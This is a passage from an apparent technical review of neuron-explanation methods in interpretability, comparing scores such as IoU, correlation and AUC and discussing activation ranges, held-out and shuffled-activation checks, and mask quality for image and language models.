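To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues selected the neurons with the largest average activations for a concept, taking the top 30% in Llama and the top 50% in BERT and GPT-2. They set each selected neuron's activation to zero either on every text or only when it was inside the concept's range. The next table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. AG-News is a set of news articles on four topics.

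| Model and dataset | Target concept, whole neuron | Target concept, range only | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27 | −26 | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87 | −85 | −16 | −6 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81 | −78 | −15 | −2 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93 | −94 | −66 | −48 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99 | −99 | −91 | −66 |

Masking only the range works better for removing a concept than masking the whole neuron. It damages the target concept nearly as much and, in GPT-2 and Llama, damages other concepts less. It also preserves more of Llama's general ability. On Wikipedia text, masking the AG-News ranges raises Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, from 7.0 to 8.0, while masking whole neurons raises it to 12.8.

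This is weaker evidence that the range has a meaning of its own. By construction, the range contains about 99% of the activations on the target concept, so masking it there is almost the same as masking the whole neuron. On other texts, some activations fall outside the range and stay unmasked, which is bound to help on those texts. We would expect this result for any two bell curves with different means. A fairer control would leave the same number of activations unmasked on the other texts, chosen at random.

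Haider and colleagues also compared texts from different parts of an activation range. For a Llama neuron that they associate mainly with science and technology, texts near the middle were about microchips, texts near the upper end mixed technology with business, and texts near the lower end mixed it with sports and world news. A top-quantile threshold would have missed the texts near the middle. But the language model that picked out these themes was given the labels and each text's position in the range, so the comparison was not blind.

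### Logical rules for transformers

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to explaining a transformer with logical formulas, although it explains features rather than neurons. A feature is a direction in a layer's output that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. Most features are exactly zero at most tokens, so zero is again a natural cutoff.

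Friedman and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in GPT-2 small. A typical rule is "'if' came earlier AND the current token is 'then'". The description of a feature joins many such rules with OR. They derived the rules from the network's weights and then tested them on text, whereas beam search searches for formulas that best match the activations. They report that around 100 rules describe a majority of the features well, but that the fit is worse in later layers.

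They also found rules that work like AND NOT. An earlier word such as "Montreal" can suppress the response that "speaks" would otherwise produce. The top-activating examples can't reveal such a rule, because the texts in which it applies have low activations. According to the abstract, these rules affect over a fourth of the features in the first layer; the introduction reports over a third of the first-layer features that have ordinary rules.

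Friedman and colleagues' test is easier than the one for images. For each feature, they used the 100 texts with the highest activations and 100 with an activation of zero, and fitted on half of them. This leaves out all the texts with activations in between. Using equal numbers of active and inactive texts also raises precision. If a rule is true for 90% of the active texts and 10% of the inactive ones, its precision in this balanced test is 0.9. If the feature is active at only 1% of tokens in ordinary text and the rule is true at the same rates, its precision falls to 0.08.

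*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracts logical rules from a transformer that classifies texts by sentiment. The rules describe how the whole network reaches its decisions, so they do not give a score for how well a formula matches a particular neuron.

### Threshold choice remains untested

No published study appears to have taken neurons in a large language model and searched for each one's best formula at several activation thresholds. La Rosa and Gilpin tested their recent search methods on images.

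*CSP-Atlas* does vary the threshold, but it starts from a programming construct and looks for the neurons that respond to it. It combines cutoffs of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 with three requirements for how consistently a neuron must be active, giving nine settings. The cutoffs are the same for all neurons, so a neuron with generally small activations could be excluded at 0.5 even if it responded only to that construct.

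Research on neurons that respond to particular languages has run into the problem of large masks. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) first selects the neurons whose activation stays above zero on all sentences in a language. This gives many neurons, and the sets for different languages overlap, so the study also uses a stricter method that compares how often a neuron is active in each language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses the same method and keeps a neuron only if this frequency exceeds the 95th percentile. This percentile applies to how often neurons are active, whereas a top-quantile threshold applies to how strongly they activate.

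The formulas for the highest possible IoU and the chance IoU also apply to language models, since they depend only on counts. A looser threshold will therefore favour common words and parts of speech over rare words. It is still unknown whether lower activations in a large model also correspond to concepts of their own. A study could begin to answer this by reporting mask sizes and testing the winning formulas on a second corpus.

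## Which scores can tell a right explanation from a wrong one?

We can test a score by taking an explanation we know is right, making it wrong on purpose, and seeing whether the score falls. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores this way, including nearly all those that earlier studies used.

The framework reduces every evaluation to two lists with one entry per location. The first list holds the neuron's activations, and the second holds numbers from 0 to 1 that indicate whether the concept is present. For a logical formula, these numbers are the ones and zeros of its mask. A score is any function of the two lists.

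Evaluations can then differ only in the function, the source of the concept labels, what counts as a location, and the dataset. This description fits both IoU on annotated pixels and GPT-4's predictions of activations on text, although the two look unrelated. Oikarinen and colleagues could therefore change only the function and hold the other three choices fixed.

### Making a right explanation wrong

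The missing labels test makes a concept too narrow. It starts with the right concept for a neuron and changes each 1 in the concept's list to 0 with probability one half. The result is like labeling a neuron "black cat" when it responds to all cats.

The extra labels test makes the concept too broad by changing randomly chosen zeros to ones, so that the number of ones doubles on average. This is like explaining a neuron that responds only to dogs as "animal".

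A sound score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in each test.

We can apply both tests to "boat" from the invented example, where the neuron is active at 500 of 100,000 pixels:

| Labels | Pixels labelled "boat" | Hits | Precision | Recall | IoU |
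|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.154 |
| Half removed | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.094 |
| Doubled at random | 800 | about 121.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.103 |

Removing half of a concept's labels at random halves both the hits and the false alarms. Precision stays the same, so it can't show on its own that a concept is too narrow. Adding labels never removes a hit, so recall can't fall, however broad the concept becomes. IoU falls in both tests because its denominator includes both false alarms and misses.

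### Which scores passed

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on eight groups of real units. Four groups came from image classifiers trained on ImageNet or Places365, two consisted of units trained to detect features of birds, and two consisted of output neurons from GPT-2 models, where each neuron predicts a particular token. They also simulated ideal neurons that are active exactly where their concept is present. The concepts for these neurons cover between 0.01% and about 50% of the inputs.

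The table gives the percentage of cases in which each score fell:

| Score | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, ideal | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, ideal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | pass |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | pass |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | pass |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | fail |
| Recall | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | fail |
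| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60 | 70.4 | 69.7 | fail |
| AUC, activation predicts concept | 52.8 | 60 | 99.99 | 100 | fail |
| AUC, concept predicts activity | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60 | fail |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | fail |

AUC measures how well one list ranks the locations that are positive in the other, so it has two versions. When half the labels are removed at random, a real neuron's precision moves slightly up or down, so it falls in roughly half of the cases. The 45.7% for precision is therefore not a partial success.

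The last row uses 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, similar to the method Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2. Correlation passes on ordinary samples but fails on this one, because so many of the inputs strongly activate the neuron that the score behaves more like recall.

Because random labels may not resemble real mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced ImageNet classes with real broader categories, and broad categories with one of their real subclasses. The results were almost the same. IoU fell for 99.8% of neurons when the category was too broad and for 91.6% when it was too narrow, while recall never fell when the category was too broad.

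Nobody knows what the neurons in the two groups of hidden neurons respond to, so Oikarinen and colleagues treated the category with the highest IoU at the top 0.5% of activations as the right answer. This gives IoU an advantage in those groups. IoU also passed in most of the other groups, where the right concept was a known class, bird feature or token.

### IoU can fail when the cutoff is very tight or loose

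One exception was a group of output neurons from a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, where IoU fell for only 57% of the neurons when labels were missing. The cutoff may be responsible, since Oikarinen and colleagues chose it separately for each score based on performance on a few neurons.

Suppose a concept is present in 100 images and a neuron is active on only four, all of which show the concept. The IoU is 4/100, or 0.04. Removing half the labels at random leaves about 52 images in the union. The IoU is then 1/52, or 0.019, if one of the four active images keeps its label, 0.038 if two do, and 0.058 if three do. The score falls by more than 0.001 in only about half of the random draws, close to the reported 57%. When the activation mask is tiny and lies inside the concept, IoU is nearly the same as precision and has the same weakness.

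A loose cutoff can make IoU fail the extra labels test. In the lighthouse example, the neuron was active at 20,000 of 100,000 pixels, including 450 of the 500 lighthouse pixels, and the IoU was 0.022. If we add the label "lighthouse" to 500 other pixels chosen at random, we gain about 98 hits, and the IoU rises to 548/20,452, or 0.027, even though half of the labels are now meaningless.

In an appendix, Oikarinen and colleagues derive the condition for such a rise, which is the same as the condition for adding a concept with OR. Their ideal neurons can't meet this condition because they are never active outside their concept. For the hidden neurons, they used only the top 0.5% of activations. IoU's good results therefore don't apply to the lowest activation ranges, where masks are large and formulas fit badly.

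### Correlation and AUC do not need a cutoff

Correlation uses the activations themselves instead of a yes/no mask. For a concept that is either present or absent, we can write it as:

correlation = (mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it) × √(q(1 − q)) / s

Here q is the share of locations with the concept and s is the standard deviation of the neuron's activations. The formula shows why correlation passes both tests. Removing half of a rare concept's labels at random leaves the difference between the means almost unchanged but shrinks the square root by about 29%. Doubling the labels at random makes the square root about 41% larger but halves the difference. In both cases the correlation falls by about 29%, however well the neuron fits the concept.

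Oikarinen and colleagues found that the difference between the means fails the missing labels test when used alone. This is because a random half of all boats activates a neuron as strongly, on average, as all boats do.

The square root also limits the scores of rare concepts. If a concept covers 0.01% of the locations and the neuron's mean activation there is ten standard deviations higher than elsewhere, the correlation is only 0.1. IoU could be close to 1 for the same neuron if the cutoff selected about as many locations as the concept covers.

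AUC avoids this limit. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which builds formulas using AUC instead of IoU. INVERT treats the neuron as a detector of the concept. The neuron's AUC is the probability that its activation is higher for a random input with the concept than for a random input without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

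To compare the scores, suppose the lighthouse neuron has the same high activation at its 500 most active pixels, an activation of 2 at the next 19,500, and 0 elsewhere:

| Score | Lighthouse | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, top 500 pixels | 0.25 | 0.012 |
| IoU, top 20,000 pixels | 0.022 | 0.25 |
| Correlation, if the highest activation is 10 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Correlation, if the highest activation is 4 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
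| AUC, in either case | 0.89 | 0.63 |

Correlation needs no cutoff, but which explanation scores best depends on how large the few highest activations are. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so it stays the same if their sizes change but their order doesn't.

This stability can let a poor explanation score well when the concept is rare. Suppose a concept is present in 50 of 50,000 images, and the neuron is more active on 500 other images than on any of those 50. The AUC is 0.99 if each image with the concept activates the neuron more than the remaining 99% of other images do. But only 50 of the neuron's 550 most active images contain the concept, so the explanation leaves out most of what activates the neuron.

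The ideal neurons show how quickly the problem grows. This table gives the average fall in each score after half the labels disappear:

| Share of inputs with the concept | IoU | Correlation | AUC, activation predicts concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |

At 0.1%, AUC barely distinguishes the right concept from a random half of it, so a search that maximizes AUC could choose "boat AND red" over "boat" because of a tiny accidental difference in score. Setting a minimum size for formulas would limit this.

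### Tests on neurons with known concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is necessary for a good score but not sufficient. So they also tested whether each score ranks right explanations above wrong ones, using mainly output neurons. They scored every pair of a neuron and a candidate explanation and summarized the ranking in one number, which is 1 if every right pair ranks above every wrong pair and close to 0 for random guessing.

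The next table gives the averages over all groups of neurons and the results for one ImageNet classifier. The first results for this classifier use the 1,000 classes, and the second add 400 units and labels for broader categories.

| Score | Average over all groups | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet, with broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| IoU or F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
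| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC, activation predicts concept | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Recall can look reliable because it works almost perfectly as long as no candidate is broader than the right answer. In the two ImageNet columns, its result drops from 1.00 to 0.08 once the list includes broader candidates. Formulas joined with OR always include broader candidates, so recall would be a very poor choice for ranking them.

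Correlation did best overall. Oikarinen and colleagues think that IoU loses information when it turns activations into a mask, and that no single cutoff suits all neurons. They warn against relying too much on this ranking of scores, because output neurons may differ from hidden ones. Training pushes an output neuron towards one class, whereas a hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

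### Testing an explanation on generated images

CoSy, the evaluation method by Kopf and colleagues, uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures from the explanation instead of relying on existing labels. The researcher runs these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network and averages the neuron's activations over each image. CoSy then compares the two sets using two scores, AUC and the difference between the mean activations divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

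Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output neurons with known classes. For ResNet-18, the average AUC was 0.98 for the true class name and 0.47 for a randomly chosen one. They also compared generated and real images of the same class in four networks. The generated images activated the neurons slightly more strongly, but the two sets of activations overlapped a great deal.

A random class name is easy to detect as a wrong explanation because it is usually unrelated to the right one. An explanation that is too narrow is harder to detect: if a neuron responds to all cats, generated pictures of black cats will activate it as strongly as pictures of cats in general, so "black cat" and "cat" get similar scores.

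Oikarinen and colleagues trace this to the labels. CoSy counts only the generated pictures as examples of the concept, even if some of the control photographs also show it, so labels are missing. A score that fell when labels were missing would also fall for right explanations, so evaluations of this kind use scores that fail the missing labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did for language models.

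Generated images are useful for finding false alarms, especially for combinations of concepts that are rare in the dataset. But a formula is awkward as a prompt because "boat OR pier", for example, doesn't specify how many images should show each, and the score could change with the proportion.

### The best of thousands of formulas is partly lucky

None of these scores accounts for how many formulas the search tried. A search can find rare concepts that match a neuron by accident, as in the earlier example with 50 active sentence pairs.

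Suppose a dataset has 2,000 photographs and a neuron is active on ten of them, chosen at random. The vocabulary has 1,000 concepts, each true for five photographs. An individual concept has about a 2.5% chance of at least one hit, so about 25 concepts will have one. The search can join several of these with OR. If their photographs don't overlap and each concept has a different hit, the scores are:

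| Concepts joined | Photographs covered | Hits | IoU in the search | Expected IoU on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 0.136 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.167 | 0.004 |

The score rises as these formulas get longer, even though none of them describes the neuron. Some of the rise for real neurons could therefore be due to chance, but chance doesn't explain why the added words are often related in meaning.

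This example exaggerates the effect for most concepts. When a concept appears in hundreds of photographs, the number of accidental hits varies proportionally much less. Formulas that join several rare objects are the most suspect.

### Held-out images, shuffled activations and significance tests

The simplest check is to search for a formula on one part of the dataset and score the best one on another. Each photograph must be entirely in one part, because neighbouring pixels aren't independent. The three-concept formula that scored well by chance would drop from 0.136 to about 0.003, while a formula that correctly describes the neuron would keep most of its score.

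Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to find an explanation and to evaluate it. Oikarinen and Weng did this for their weighted sums in 2024. Mu and Andreas, as well as La Rosa and colleagues, report IoUs for their image formulas on the same images they used in the search.

Testing an explanation on held-out images shows whether its original score was luck, but not how much of the score comes from mask size. If a neuron is weakly active over a quarter of all pixels, "black OR blue OR grey" will score about as well on new photographs as on the old ones, because the IoU expected by chance is high in both.

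Shuffling the activations can reveal both problems. As in the check for low activation ranges, the researcher moves each activation mask to a different photograph and repeats the search. Any score that remains comes from size, luck or position in the frame. For example, a neuron that is always active near the top of the image will still overlap with the sky after shuffling.

The search must be rerun on the shuffled activations with as many candidates as before. The original search chose its best formula from thousands, so rescoring only that formula would miss the high scores that a search this large can find by chance.

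The real formula has a 1 in 20 probability of scoring higher than the winners of 19 shuffled searches by chance. At about two minutes per search, running 19 shuffles for each of 50 neurons would take about 32 hours on one graphics processor, so the check is practical for a sample of neurons. A researcher who tested all 512 neurons in a layer this way should expect about 26 to pass even if none of them matched any concept.

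INVERT is the only method here that comes with a significance test for formulas, which Kopf and colleagues describe as part of its AUC measure. Such a test is straightforward for one formula chosen in advance. If an unrelated concept appears in 50 images of a large dataset, its AUC will vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04, so an AUC of 0.6 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

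But the best of 1,000 unrelated concepts of this size would have an AUC of about 0.63 on average, so a test of the best-scoring one must account for the number of candidates. The usual correction divides the significance level by that number. With 12 billion possible formulas, 0.05 becomes about 4 × 10⁻¹². That threshold is too strict because many formulas have almost the same mask. Testing only the top formula on held-out images removes the need for the correction.

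### When the concept masks are wrong

All the scores depend on the labels being correct. If annotators overlook a random half of the boats, the effect is the same as in the missing labels test. A neuron that detects boats perfectly would then have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.5, and we might mistake the annotators' omissions for a fault in the neuron.

Poor labels can matter more than the choice of score. In the ImageNet test with broader categories, Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the true labels with an image-and-text model's estimates. The result for IoU fell from 0.88 to 0.70 and that for correlation from 0.94 to 0.70, so correlation lost its advantage.

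La Rosa and Gilpin tested how such errors affect formulas. They compared the model-made masks of their open-vocabulary method with human masks of the same images. They explained all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using ADE20K and five activation ranges:

| Activation range | IoU, human masks | IoU, model-made masks | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
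| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The average scores are similar, and La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that model-made masks don't noticeably reduce the quality of the explanations. But in the highest range, the two kinds of masks lead to different concepts almost half the time. So similar IoUs are not evidence that two sets of masks lead to the same explanation of a neuron.

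Some differences are harmless. One neuron gets "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with model-made ones, and both probably refer to the same kind of object. Others are mistakes, such as vertical tanks that the segmentation model labels as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute 12% of the concepts to differences in how finely the masks divide things, as with "mountain" and "hill". Another 17% are pairs that appear together in more than half of the images that activate the explanation. The remaining 19% rarely or never appear together, often because the vocabulary lacks the right concept.

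Model-made masks can make it easier to add a missing concept. Neuron 1 seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but ADE20K has no label for either, so the search returned "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words to the list and generated new masks. The new formula included the added concepts and had a higher IoU. The search leaves out an unsuitable word unless it raises the score. But every added word increases the chance of a lucky match, so a revised formula should be tested on images that weren't used to revise it.

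The effect of the masks was much larger on Pascal VOC, where annotators marked only 20 kinds of object. Replacing human masks with model-made ones raised the mean IoU for the lowest activation range from 0.077 to 0.189, and recall from 0.09 to 0.28. For the highest range, IoU fell from 0.077 to 0.051, and precision from 0.106 to 0.058.

Mask size probably explains both changes. The segmentation model labels every pixel, including background that the annotators left blank, so the concepts cover more of each image. This helps them match the large masks of low activations but adds false positives when the activation mask is small. The neurons were the same in both cases, so the higher IoU for the lowest range doesn't mean anyone understood them better.

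Accurate masks can also mislead if the images are unsuitable. La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K to explain a network trained only to recognize bird species. One of its neurons matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, far above the usual values, and another matched "car" with 0.22. These neurons may well be active on pool tables and cars, but knowing that does little to explain how the network tells birds apart.

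Human ratings revealed the problem, but IoU did not. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how many of the concepts in an explanation were relevant to the network's task. For the bird network, explanations based on ADE20K's human-made masks averaged 1.51, while those based on model-made masks of bird photographs averaged 4.30.
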